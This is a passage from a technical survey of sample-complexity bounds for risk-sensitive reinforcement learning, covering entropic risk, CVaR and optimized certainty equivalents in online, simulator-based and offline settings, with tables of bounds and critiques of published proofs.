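Essakine and Vernade identify the ratio as a chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here the two are the distribution of trajectories the agent experiences and a reweighted version in which bad trajectories are more likely. A large value means the agent rarely experiences the trajectories that determine its score.

The table lists the exponential part of each regret bound when $G=H$.

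| Regret bound | Exponential factor | At $\beta=0.5$, $H=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSVI, 2020 | $e^{\beta H^2+\beta H}$ | about $10^{91}$ |
| OCE-VI, 2023 | about $e^{\beta H^2/4}$ | about $5\times10^{21}$ |
| RSVI2, 2021, and distributional methods, 2024 | $e^{\beta H}$ | about 22,000 |
| Entropic-BPI, 2026 | $e^{\beta H/2}$ | 148 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm, 2026 | $e^{\beta H/2}$ | 148 |

The main term of the last upper bound dominates only in very long runs, because the bound also has a second term of order $e^{\beta H}S^2AH/\beta$, which grows only logarithmically with K. With 10 states and 5 actions, the main term exceeds the second only after about two billion episodes, even ignoring constants.

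The main purpose of Entropic-BPI is to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best and then stop. It computes an upper limit on the error in W and stops once this limit is a small enough fraction of W itself. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{SAH}{\beta^2\varepsilon^2}\big(e^{\beta G/2}-e^{-\beta G/2}\big)^2,$$

which again matches a lower bound up to logarithms. The obvious alternative is to run one of the earlier regret algorithms and return a randomly chosen policy from those it played, but the guarantee for this contains $e^{2\beta H}$. The constant in the published theorem for Entropic-BPI exceeds $10^{25}$, so the bound shows how the cost grows but is of no use for planning an experiment.

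Using $G$ instead of $H$ matters when rewards are sparse. If a task gives a reward of at most 1, and only at the end, then $G=1$ however long the episode lasts. The factor in the number of episodes is then at most about $e^{\beta}$, so a long horizon alone does not cause exponential growth.

Essakine and Vernade regard this exponential growth as a consequence of risk sensitivity rather than a reason to reject entropic risk, which keeps an exact recursion on the original states. They contrast it with CVaR, which needs an additional variable and, for its best guarantees, assumptions about the distribution of returns. Chen's 2026 proof removed those assumptions for static CVaR, so the comparison favours entropic risk less than they suggest.

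### Discounted rewards and a simulator

Mortensen and Talebi study the recursive objective with discounting and a generative model. Their algorithm draws N next states for each state-action pair, fits a model to them and runs value iteration on that model. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows like $e^{2\beta/(1-\gamma)}$, as does their bound for all utilities, while their lower bound grows like $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$. At $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.95$, these two factors are about $4.9\times10^8$ and $2.2\times10^4$.

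In October 2026, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, closed this exponential gap. They kept the algorithm and improved the analysis. For a fixed policy with value V, let h be the expectation of $e^{-\beta V(s')}$ over the next state, and $\hat h$ its average over the N samples. Discounting shrinks errors by $\gamma$ at each step, so the total error in the policy's value is at most

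$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,\beta}\,\max_{s,a}\,\big|\ln\hat h-\ln h\big|.$$

Because of the logarithm, the error in the risk estimate depends on the relative error of $\hat h$. The exponentials all lie between $m=e^{-\beta/(1-\gamma)}$ and 1. An argument that uses only this range gives an absolute error of order $1/\sqrt N$. Since $h$ can be as small as $m$, the relative error could be as large as $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}/\sqrt N$. Making this bound small requires $N$ to grow like $e^{2\beta/(1-\gamma)}$, as in the earlier upper bound.

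This combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. If h is close to m, then nearly all the exponentials are close to m too, and they vary very little. The Bhatia–Davis inequality makes this precise by limiting the variance of a variable between m and 1 with mean h to $(1-h)(h-m)$. With this variance, Bernstein's inequality gives a squared relative error of order

$$\frac1N\cdot\frac{(1-h)(h-m)}{h^2}\;\le\;\frac1N\cdot\frac{(1-m)^2}{4m}\;\approx\;\frac{e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}}{4N},$$

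plus a smaller term. N therefore only has to grow like $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$. Essakine and Vernade had used a closely related variance bound for tasks of fixed length.

The fraction is largest when the next state's value is 0 with probability $m/(1+m)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ otherwise. This distribution is almost identical to the rare-failure gamble with H replaced by the effective horizon.

Every entry in the next table is multiplied by $SA/(\beta^2\varepsilon^2)$ and leaves out constants and logarithms. L is the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

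| Goal | Earlier upper bound | Upper bound, October 2026 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values within $\varepsilon$ | $L^2e^{2\beta L}$ | $L^2e^{\beta L}$ | $e^{\beta L}$ |
| Policy within $\varepsilon$ | $L^2\min\{S,L^2\}\,e^{2\beta L}$ | $L^2\min\{S,L^2\}\,e^{\beta L}$ | $e^{\beta L}$ |

The second row contains a minimum because there are two ways to prove that the chosen policy is good. One controls the errors of all $A^S$ policies at once, which introduces a factor of $S$. The other estimates the optimal values more precisely and then bounds how much an agent can lose by acting greedily on them, which introduces a factor of $L^2$.

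With 10 states, 5 actions, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the new theorem still requires about 390 billion samples to estimate all values, which range from 0 to 20, to within 1 at 95 per cent confidence.

What remains is a polynomial gap of $L^2$ for values, a factor of 400 at $\gamma=0.95$, and up to $L^4$, or 160,000, for policies. One source of the gap is the step that bounds the total error by L times the largest one-step error, as if the worst error recurred at every future step. For tasks of fixed length, Essakine and Vernade avoid this by adding up variances. With discounting, the exponential Bellman equation becomes

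$$W(s)=e^{-\beta r(s,a)}\Big(\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big)^{\gamma},$$

and because of the power $\gamma$ it is no longer linear in the next W. Bahrami and colleagues therefore could not obtain their result by replacing H with L in the finite-horizon proof.

The risk-neutral case suggests that the upper and lower bounds for values are both loose. As $\beta$ tends to zero, the upper bound approaches order $SAL^4/\varepsilon^2$, although $SAL^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for an agent that maximises the mean. When $\beta$ is a few times $1/L$, the lower bound is only of order $SAL^2/\varepsilon^2$. If mild risk aversion requires about as many samples as risk neutrality, each bound is off by a factor of $L$, the effective horizon.

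## A three-state problem that no algorithm can learn, and the general sample bounds

The sample bounds for entropic risk can be large but are finite, whereas some other OCEs have no finite bound, even with a simulator and only three states. Mortensen and Talebi prove this for recursive OCEs with discounting and identify the utilities for which this happens.

The example has a start state, a good state and a bad state. The start state gives no reward and leads to the good state with probability p, and to the bad state otherwise. The good state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the bad state gives 0 forever. There is only one action, so the agent only has to estimate the value of the start state.

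The effective horizon is $H'=1/(1-\gamma)$. The good state has value $H'$ and the bad state has value 0, so the start state has value $\gamma\,\mathrm{OCE}_u(X)$, where $X$ equals $H'$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The table gives the start state's value at $\gamma=0.95$ ($H'=20$) and includes the logarithmic utility $u(t)=\ln(1+t)$, which is minus infinity for losses of 1 or more.

| Score | Bad state impossible | One chance in a million | One chance in a thousand |
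|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19 | 19.00 | 18.98 |
| CVaR, $\tau=0.05$ | 19 | 19.00 | 18.62 |
| Mean-variance, $c=0.5$ | 19 | 19.00 | 18.79 |
| Entropic, $\beta=0.5$ | 19 | 18.96 | 13.04 |
| Logarithmic | 19 | 3.80 | 3.79 |
| Worst case | 19 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the value falls continuously as the probability of the bad state rises from zero, although it falls steeply for entropic risk. In the last two rows, the value jumps down as soon as that probability is above zero.

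### Where the jump comes from

Let $\xi$ be the largest loss that u can score, which is 0 for the worst-case utility and 1 for the logarithmic one. If the bad state has any chance at all, a b above $\xi$ brings a shortfall of more than $\xi$ with positive probability, and the expected utility is minus infinity. In the consumption story from the first section, the agent can spend at most $\xi$ in advance, however unlikely the bad state is. The rest of the good outcome, $H'-\xi$, counts only through u. Since u has a slope of at most 1 for gains, the agent does best to spend as much in advance as it can, so the OCE is at most $\xi+u(H'-\xi)$. When p leaves 1, the value of the start state therefore drops by at least

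$$\gamma\,\big[(H'-\xi)-u(H'-\xi)\big].$$

The published proof gives this gap as $\gamma(H'-\xi)$, without the second term. That is correct for the worst-case utility, where $u(H'-\xi)=0$, but not in general. For the logarithmic utility, the published formula gives a gap of 18.05, which would leave the start state with a value of at most 0.95. Its true value is close to 3.80, and the correct gap is 15.2. The theorem still holds because it only needs some positive gap, but the error changes which accuracies the proof covers, since $\varepsilon$ must be less than half the gap.

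### Why more samples do not help

Under the worst-case objective with $p=1-10^{-6}$, the true value is 0. In 100,000 samples from the start state, the simulator returns no failure with probability $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx0.905$. If no failure appears, the agent has the same data as it would at $p=1$, where the correct answer is 19. An algorithm that is reliable at $p=1$ has to answer about 19 on such data, so at $p=1-10^{-6}$ it is wrong about nine times in ten.

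If the agent answers 0 out of caution, it is wrong at $p=1$. An answer halfway between is off by 9.5 in both cases. Three million samples reduce the chance of seeing no failure to 5 per cent, but if the failure probability were one in a billion, the same number of samples would almost certainly show no failure. In general, an algorithm that takes N samples and succeeds at $p=1$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ fails at a smaller p with probability at least $(1-\delta)\,p^N$. For any N, this bound can be made arbitrarily close to $1-\delta$ by choosing p close enough to 1.

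Choosing an action is no easier than estimating a value. Mortensen and Talebi give the start state two actions. One always leads to the good state, and the other does so with probability p. The agent doesn't know which is which. If neither action fails in 100,000 samples, the data contain almost no information about which one is safe. Whatever rule the agent uses, it picks the risky action at least 45 per cent of the time under at least one of the two possible labellings. Each such mistake lowers the worst-case score by 19.

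All the randomness in these examples lies in a single transition, so applying the OCE once to the total reward gives the same kind of jump. Mortensen and Talebi point out that the impossibility result therefore also holds for static OCEs.

### What the theorem needs

The theorem excludes utilities with $u(t)=t$ for every gain, because the agent can then set b to the worst outcome and obtain the ordinary mean, whatever u does for losses. It covers every other utility without full domain, but only if the horizon is long enough. Suppose u is finite for losses of up to 100 and $H'$ is 20. No shortfall then exceeds 20, so the agent never incurs a loss for which u is minus infinity, and it can learn. The theorem chooses a discount factor close enough to 1 to make such losses possible. For a problem with a given discount factor, the practical test is roughly whether $u(-H')$ is finite.

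The theorem also requires that the failure probability can be arbitrarily small. If the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then p is either exactly 1 or at most 0.999, and about 3,000 samples without a failure rule out the second case at 95 per cent confidence. This is why Deng and colleagues' finite bound for the worst-case objective, which depends on the smallest positive transition probability, does not contradict the theorem. With the logarithmic utility, the agent would still have to estimate p, but below 0.999 the value changes continuously with p, so ordinary estimation works. A minimum probability is easy to justify for a game with dice, but for a drug or a machine it is often unknown whether a very rare failure can happen at all.

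### The general upper bound

The plug-in method works if u has full domain. Mortensen and Talebi's algorithm, MB-OCE-VI, extends their algorithm for entropic risk to other OCEs and again draws N next states for each state and action. It then runs value iteration on the fitted model, starting with a value of $H'/2$ everywhere. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.95$ it takes 45 sweeps to solve the fitted model to within 1.

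Let $T=NSA$ be the total number of samples. To estimate all values to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{32\,\gamma^2\,SA\,H'^2\,u(-H')^2}{\varepsilon^2}\;\ln\!\left(\frac{8\,\gamma\,SA\,H'^2\,u'(-H')}{\delta\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $u'(-H')$ is the slope of u at a loss of $H'$. In their May 2026 preprint, Mortensen and Talebi leave $\delta$ out of the logarithm. The same number of samples would then guarantee any level of confidence, which is impossible. The version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* has $\delta$ in the right place.

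The proof has three steps. The first bounds the effect of errors in the transition probabilities. OCEs are monotone and add sure amounts at face value, so changing every next-state value by at most x changes the OCE by at most x. Discounting then shrinks this by $\gamma$ at each step, and the errors from all future steps add up to at most

$$\gamma H'\,\max_{s,a}\,\sup_{b}\,\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,u\big(V^*(s')-b\big)\Big|.$$

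Mortensen and Talebi state this as a lemma for a fixed policy, and in the proof of the theorem they write out only why the estimated values are not too low. Applying the same argument to the Bellman equation for the optimal values shows that the estimates are neither too low nor too high.

For a fixed b, the sum is the error of an ordinary average. But the b with the largest error depends on the sample, so the bound must hold for every b at once. The second step places a grid over the interval from 0 to $H'$, which contains every b that needs to be considered. Changing b changes the utility by at most $u'(-H')$ times the change in b, so a finite grid is fine enough. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of grid points.

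The last step applies Hoeffding's inequality to every grid point, state and action. The utility varies over a range of at most $|u(-H')|$, as in the bonus of OCE-VI, and the required number of samples grows with the square of this range. The published proof uses an interval twice as wide as necessary, so the constant 32 could be 8.

Finding a good policy takes more samples than estimating values. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value can lose $2\varepsilon$ at each step and $2\varepsilon H'$ in total. To keep the total loss within $\varepsilon$, it has to estimate values $2H'$ times as precisely, which takes $4H'^2$ times as many samples. The next table lists the resulting bounds. Entries in the third column are to be multiplied by $SA/\varepsilon^2$ and omit constants and logarithms. The last column compares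 the number of samples at $H'=20$ with the number for the mean, again ignoring the logarithm.

| Score | $-u(-H')$ | Samples for a policy within $\varepsilon$ | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $H'$ | $H'^6$ | 1 |
| CVaR | $H'/\tau$ | $H'^6/\tau^2$ | 400 at $\tau=0.05$ |
| Mean-variance, $c=0.5$ | $H'+H'^2/2$ | $H'^8$ | 121 |
| Worst case | infinite | no finite number | |

The mean-variance bound has the largest power of the horizon, but it exceeds the bound for CVaR at 0.05 only when $H'$ is above 38. For entropic risk, the theorem gives an exponential bound, and the bound from Bahrami and colleagues is much smaller.

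The row for the mean shows how loose the theorem's bounds are. In the risk-neutral case, $H'^3$ is enough for both values and policies, and the plug-in method achieves this, so most of the excess in that row must come from the proof rather than the algorithm. With 10 states, 5 actions and $\gamma=0.95$, the bounds for estimating all values to within 1 at 95 per cent confidence are 3.4 billion samples for the mean and 1.7 trillion for CVaR at 0.05.

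Mortensen and Talebi also prove that for every utility with full domain, any algorithm needs at least some positive multiple of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The upper bound's dependence on $S$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$ is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors. How the number of samples needed depends on the horizon is still open in general, and they conjecture that both bounds can be improved.

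### Recursive CVaR with a simulator

For CVaR there are sharper results. Deng and colleagues prove that $SAH'^4/(\tau^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, up to logarithms, and that some problems require at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma\tau)\,SA\,H'^4}{\tau\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a fixed $\tau$ below 1, the two bounds grow in the same way with the horizon and differ by a factor of about $1/\tau$.

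Their hard problem has a state with zero reward. Each action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, or back to the same state. Suppose $\tau=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.95$, and one action reaches the good state with probability 0.95125 and the other with probability 0.95025. For an agent that maximises the mean, the choice changes the value by only 0.001. CVaR at 0.05 multiplies the chance of staying by 20, to 0.975 for the first action and 0.995 for the second. Under these reweighted probabilities, reaching the good state takes 40 steps on average with the first action and 200 with the second, and the values are 6.4 and 1.7. The agent therefore has to detect a difference of 0.001 between two probabilities, which takes on the order of 50,000 samples of each action.

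The example also explains the fourth power of the horizon. Under the reweighted probabilities, the expected stay is about $H'$ steps, and at each step a small error in the chance of escaping is multiplied by a gain of about $H'$. The resulting error in the value is therefore about $H'^2$ times as large, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of this factor, $H'^4$. In the risk-neutral case, the expected stay is $H'$ steps only if escapes really are rare. The observed frequency of a rare event varies little, which removes one factor of $H'$. Here escapes are common and only the reweighting makes them seem rare, so that factor remains.

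If $\tau$ is at least $\gamma$, the reweighting is so mild that the saving returns, and both bounds become $SAH'^3/\varepsilon^2$, as for the mean. At $\gamma=0.95$ this requires $\tau\ge0.95$, which is hardly risk-averse. (The lower-bound proof uses a single hard state and obtains the factor $SA$ by assuming that the learner samples every state and action equally often. Including many copies of the hard state should remove this assumption.)

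### Is the right dependence $1/\tau^2$?

Mortensen and Talebi give another lower bound for CVaR, of order

$$\frac{SA\,H'^2}{\tau^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

It depends less strongly on the horizon than the bound of Deng and colleagues, but more strongly on $\tau$. The preprint's abstract calls $1/\tau^2$ the correct dependence, while the journal version's abstract says only that the lower bound scales this way. Both versions use the same proof, which fails for small $\tau$.

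The proof goes back to the three-state problem and compares a version with probability p to one with probability $p+\alpha$. Under CVaR, the start state is worth

$$\gamma H'\,\max\left\{1-\frac{1-p}{\tau},\,0\right\}.$$

As the failure probability $1-p$ rises from 0 to $\tau$, this value falls linearly from $\gamma H'$ to 0, and then stays there. CVaR thus spreads the worst-case score's jump over an interval of width $\tau$. Inside the interval, changing the probability by $\alpha$ changes the value by $\gamma\alpha H'/\tau$. The proof relies on this large change, but it sets $p=(1+\tau)/2$. The failure probability is then $(1-\tau)/2$, which lies inside the interval only if $\tau$ is at least one third. At $\tau=0.05$, the failure probability is 0.475, so both versions of the problem have a value of 0 and the agent doesn't need to tell them apart.

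One of the paper's lemmas requires $p\ge1-\tau$. With $p=1-\tau$, the rest of the argument works for $\tau$ below one half. The observed failure frequency has variance of about $\tau/N$, and the agent needs to estimate the failure probability to within about $\varepsilon\tau/H'$, which takes $N\approx H'^2/(\tau\varepsilon^2)$ samples. So the proof supports a lower bound of $SAH'^2/(\tau\varepsilon^2)$. For policies, this is weaker than Deng and colleagues' bound by a factor of about $H'^2$. When $\tau$ is one third or more, $1/\tau^2$ is at most three times $1/\tau$, so the difference hardly matters. The theorem also covers mixtures of the mean and CVaR, which need the same correction. For any fixed mixture, the corrected bound still grows in proportion to $H'^2/\varepsilon^2$.

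No other proof could establish the $1/\tau^2$ lower bound, because the plug-in method needs fewer samples than that when $\tau$ is very small. For one state and action, let $\hat b$ be the best b for the sampled values of $V^*$. Chen's comparison with a budget of 0, from the proof for static CVaR, limits the average shortfall below $\hat b$ to $\tau H'$. No single shortfall exceeds $H'$, so the mean square is at most $\tau H'^2$, and a version of Bernstein's inequality limits the error in the average shortfall to about $H'\sqrt{\tau/N}$. CVaR divides the shortfall by $\tau$, so the one-step estimate is too high by at most about $H'/\sqrt{\tau N}$. The same limit on the average shortfall holds for the true best b under the true distribution, so the estimate is too low by at most about the same amount.

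Discounted over all future steps, the error in the values is at most $H'$ times as large. To estimate all values to within $\varepsilon$, the plug-in method thus needs about

$$\frac{SA\,H'^4}{\tau\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithms. Deng and colleagues also use Bernstein's inequality, but only for $\tau\ge\gamma$, and they replace the variance of the shortfall with the variance of the whole next-state value. The factor $1/\tau$ that separates their two bounds enters because their proof never uses the fact that large shortfalls are rare.

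The table compares the bounds at $H'=20$. All entries are multiplied by $SA/\varepsilon^2$ and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Order | $\tau=0.05$ | $\tau=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, policies, general OCE theorem | $H'^6/\tau^2$ | $2.6\times10^{10}$ | $6.4\times10^{15}$ |
| Upper, policies, 2025 | $H'^4/\tau^2$ | $6.4\times10^{7}$ | $1.6\times10^{13}$ |
| Upper, values, variance argument | $H'^4/\tau$ | $3.2\times10^{6}$ | $1.6\times10^{9}$ |
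| Lower, policies, 2025 | $(1-\gamma\tau)H'^4/\tau$ | $3.0\times10^{6}$ | $1.6\times10^{9}$ |
| Lower, both goals, 2026, as printed | $H'^2/\tau^2$ | $1.6\times10^{5}$ | $4.0\times10^{10}$ |
| Lower, both goals, 2026, corrected | $H'^2/\tau$ | $8.0\times10^{3}$ | $4.0\times10^{6}$ |

The printed lower bound is consistent with the variance argument at $\tau=0.05$, but at $\tau=0.0001$ it is 25 times the number of samples that the argument needs for values. The conflict starts when $\tau$ falls below about $1/H'^2$ and grows without limit as $\tau$ shrinks, so constants cannot explain it. The printed bound also fails for policies once $\tau$ is less than about $1/H'^4$. An agent that acts greedily on its estimated values needs at most about $H'^2$ times as many samples as are needed for the values, or $SAH'^6/(\tau\varepsilon^2)$, which is below the printed bound for such $\tau$.

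The extra $H'^2$ for policies is probably unnecessary. Deng and colleagues avoid it, but their proof has a gap because it takes an error bound for a policy fixed in advance and applies it to the policy learned from the same samples. A standard technique from risk-neutral theory should close the gap. It fixes the value of one state at a time, so the values of the other states no longer depend on the samples drawn from that state. It then repeats the argument for a grid of fixed values, which adds only a logarithmic factor. Combined with the variance argument, this would give $SAH'^4/(\tau\varepsilon^2)$ for policies too, which matches the lower bound of Deng and colleagues for any $\tau$ not close to 1. The right dependence on $\tau$ would then be $1/\tau$, as it is for estimating a single CVaR.

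The variance argument also seems to work for any utility with full domain. At the best b, the slopes of u average 1. Because u is concave, the penalty for a loss is at most the size of the loss times the slope of u at that loss, so the expected penalty is at most $H'$. The mean squared penalty is then at most $H'\,|u(-H')|$, which can replace $u(-H')^2$ in the general bound. At $H'=20$, this reduces the number of samples by a factor of 20 for CVaR at 0.05 and by a factor of 11 for mean-variance at $c=0.5$. For entropic risk, it reduces $e^{2\beta H'}$ to $e^{\beta H'}$, the same exponent that Bahrami and colleagues obtained with an inequality specific to exponentials.

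## Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must choose a policy from a fixed dataset, without acting. The dataset contains $K$ trajectories produced by a logging policy $\mu$. For example, it might record the treatments that doctors chose and what happened to their patients. An offline agent cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action, as an online agent can, so the error carries over into its final policy.

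Suppose a log holds 1,000 choices between the two actions from the first section, and the logging policy took the safe action 980 times. The 20 records of the risky action contain no loss with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82 per cent. In that case, the risky action's estimated CVaR at 0.05 is 10, compared with 8 for the safe action, so the agent chooses the risky action even though its true CVaR is $-10$.

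An exploration bonus would make this worse, because it favours the action with few records. Offline algorithms subtract the bonus instead, a principle known as pessimism. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this rules out the rarely visited actions that an online agent might seek out. For CVaR at 0.05, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a penalty of about $2{,}448/\sqrt N$ at 95 per cent confidence, which is 547 for the risky action's 20 records and 78 for the safe action's 980. No reward is below $-90$, so the risky action's score is cut off at $-90$. The agent chooses the safe action, which scores $8-78=-70$.

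### Coverage

Pessimism cannot make up for a log with too few records of the right action. If the logging policy had taken the risky action 980 times, with 10 losses, and the safe action 20 times, receiving 8 each time, the risky action would score $-89$ and the safe one $-90$. The agent would choose the risky action because 20 records of the safe one are too few to rule out a rare disaster. In the same proportions, it would need about 680,000 records before the safe action scored higher.

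The concentrability coefficient measures this problem. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state s and takes action a at step h. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability and the logging policy's:

$$C^*=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

In the second log, $C^*$ is 50 for an agent that maximises CVaR, because the logging policy takes that agent's optimal action only 2 per cent of the time. For an agent that maximises the mean, the risky action is optimal and $C^*$ is 1.02. A log from people who tried to maximise average reward can therefore be poor data for learning a cautious policy.

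### Pessimistic value iteration for OCEs

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, by Hanzhen Wang and five co-authors, gives algorithms for both recursive and static OCEs. The recursive one, DOCE-PVI, estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the log. It then works backwards through the recursive Bellman equation, subtracts a penalty from the value of every action and keeps the result between 0 and $H-h+1$. Apart from a small term for errors in the rewards, the penalty is

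$$\big[u(H-h)-u(-(H-h))\big]\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(SAHK/\delta)}{\max\{1,N_h(s,a)\}}}.$$

The bracket is the range of the utility over every possible difference between a next-state value and b. For any fixed b, the range is at most $|u(-(H-h))|$, the multiplier in OCE-VI's bonus. The penalty is therefore twice as large as necessary for the mean, but no larger than necessary for CVaR, because CVaR's utility is zero for all gains.

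A pessimistic algorithm must rule out estimates that are too high, which is harder for an OCE than ruling out those that are too low. The published proof sketch fixes b at its best value for the true distribution, which rules out only estimates that are too low. A grid over b, like the one in Mortensen and Talebi's proof, would also rule out estimates that are too high and would increase only the logarithm in the bound.

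The static algorithm, SOCE-PVI, runs pessimistic value iteration in the augmented MDP, subtracting

$$2HL_u\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(SAHK/\delta)}{\max\{1,N_h(s,a)\}}}$$

at each step, whatever the budget. It then chooses the starting budget with the highest sum of b and pessimistic value.

Here $L_u$ is the Lipschitz constant of the utility, its steepest slope between $-H$ and $H$. It equals 1 for the mean, $1/\tau$ for CVaR, $1+2cH$ for mean-variance and $e^{\beta H}$ for entropic risk. Because $u(0)=0$, the absolute value of the utility on that interval is at most $HL_u$, so $L_u$ sets the scale of the penalty. This bound can be loose. For entropic risk with $\beta=0.5$ and $H=10$, $HL_u$ is 1,484, but the largest absolute value of the utility is 295.

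The Lipschitz constant also limits the loss from rounding the budget. SOCE-PVI keeps budgets on a grid with spacing $\varsigma$. Moving the starting budget by $\varsigma$ changes the objective by at most $(1+L_u)\varsigma$, which is 0.21 for CVaR at 0.05 with a spacing of 0.01. Hanzhen Wang and colleagues assume that the best budget on the grid lies within $\varsigma$ of the best budget overall. That could fail if the objective has two peaks, as in the two-step problem, but the bound holds without this assumption because the grid point nearest to the best budget is within $\varsigma$ of it. However, the bound covers only the starting budget. Unless rewards are multiples of $\varsigma$, the agent has to round again after every step, and each rounding can lower the objective by up to another $L_u\varsigma$.

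### What the upper bounds guarantee

For the static objective, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most order

$$H^2L_u\sqrt{\frac{C^*S}{K}}+(1+L_u)\varsigma,$$

up to logarithms. For CVaR at 0.05, the same guarantee as for the mean takes 400 times as many trajectories. (The proof assumes that the optimal policy uses one action in each state. A policy that depends on the budget may use several, which can turn S into SA.)

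For the recursive objective, the published bound is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[1+u(H-h)-u(-(H-h))\big]\sqrt{\frac{C^*S}{K}}.$$

Unlike the bound for OCE-VI, this bound has no product of slopes, and it cannot hold in general. Its proof relies on a lemma that carries errors in next-state values back as a plain average. Suppose 5 per cent of patients get worse after a treatment, and the estimated value is 0.1 too low for them and exact for everyone else. The average error is 0.005, but CVaR at 0.05 depends only on the patients who got worse, so its error is 0.1.

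The difference becomes very large over many steps. In Du and colleagues' chain of rare states, with $\tau=0.05$ and ten steps, one trajectory in 512 billion reaches the last state on average. A log of 100 billion trajectories has an 82 per cent chance of never reaching it, in which case the agent has to guess the right action there. If one action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, a wrong guess lowers the recursive score by 1. Yet if the logging policy chose between the two actions with equal probability, $C^*$ is only 2, and with 11 states the published formula gives an error of about 0.013, ignoring logarithmic factors.

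Replacing the plain average with the reweighted one from the OCE-VI proof repairs the argument, but it reintroduces the square root of the product of slopes. The log has to cover the states to which the risk-averse score gives more weight, even if the optimal policy rarely visits them.

### Lower bounds

Hanzhen Wang and colleagues also prove that on some problems any algorithm falls short, under either objective, by at least order

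$$\big[u(\rho H-b^*)-u(-b^*)\big]\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{K}},$$

where $\rho$ is a fraction of the horizon. The number $b^*$ is the best b for a gamble that pays $\rho H$ with probability $1/(2H)$ and otherwise nothing. The table compares the bracket with the Lipschitz constant in the upper bound, for $H=10$ and $\rho=0.5$.

| Score | $L_u$ | Bracket in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 5 |
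| Mean-variance, $c=0.5$ | 11 | 0.55 |
| CVaR, $\tau=0.05$ | 20 | 0 |
| Entropic, $\beta=0.5$ | 148 | 1.9 |

The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on $C^*$, S and K. For the mean they differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$, but for the other scores the lower bound gives little information about how much harder risk aversion makes learning. The good outcome is rare in the problems used to prove the lower bound, and a risk-averse agent gives little weight to a rare gain. CVaR ignores that gain at every level below $1-1/(2H)$, which is 0.95 here, so the lower bound is zero at those levels. The paper gives an exponential factor for entropic risk, but it uses a convex utility, which describes a risk-seeking agent and does not define an OCE.

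Hard problems for CVaR need a rare loss instead. If that loss has probability about $\tau$, as in the lower bound for online static CVaR, a rough calculation gives a shortfall of order $H\sqrt{C^*S/(\tau K)}$.

For recursive entropic risk with discounting, there are bounds with matching exponents. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, consider N independently drawn records and prove that finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can require at least order

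$$\frac{SC\,L}{\beta^2\varepsilon^2}\left(e^{\beta L}+e^{-\beta L}-2\right)$$

of them, where L is the effective horizon. C is a version of the concentrability coefficient that caps the numerator at $1/S$, so states that the optimal policy visits very often need no extra coverage. At $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is about 220 times its risk-neutral limit.

Bahrami and colleagues' algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, uses a variance-based penalty. For small $\varepsilon$, its upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $L/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends in any state. The factor $1/d_{\min}$ accounts for the possibility that an error in the least-visited state reaches the start at full size. It also makes the bound infinite if the optimal policy never visits some state, and they leave open the problem of removing it.

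*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang et al., 2024) presents an earlier method for the same objective. It builds on an equivalence between risk-sensitive agents and agents that plan for unfavourable changes in the transition probabilities. According to Bahrami and colleagues, the method's guarantee requires the log to cover all policies even under such changes. This is much more coverage than $C^*$ requires, but it includes the states that matter after reweighting.

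### Large state spaces

When there are too many states to count visits to each one, Hanzhen Wang and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features $\phi(s,a)$. For each b, the recursive algorithm uses ridge regression to predict $u(\hat V_{h+1}(s')-b)$ from the features, then searches for the b that maximizes b plus this prediction. The regression can give some records negative weight, so this sum may no longer be concave in b. The static algorithm instead uses regression to predict the next value at the reduced budget.

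In both, the penalty is proportional to $g_h=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N_h}$, where the matrix $\Lambda_h$ adds up the features in the log. The penalty is small for an action that nobody tried if its features resemble those of recorded actions. For the static objective, the shortfall is at most order

$$d\,HL_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[g_1+\dots+g_H\big]+(1+L_u)\varsigma,$$

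where each $g_h$ is the value at the state and action that the optimal policy reaches at step h.

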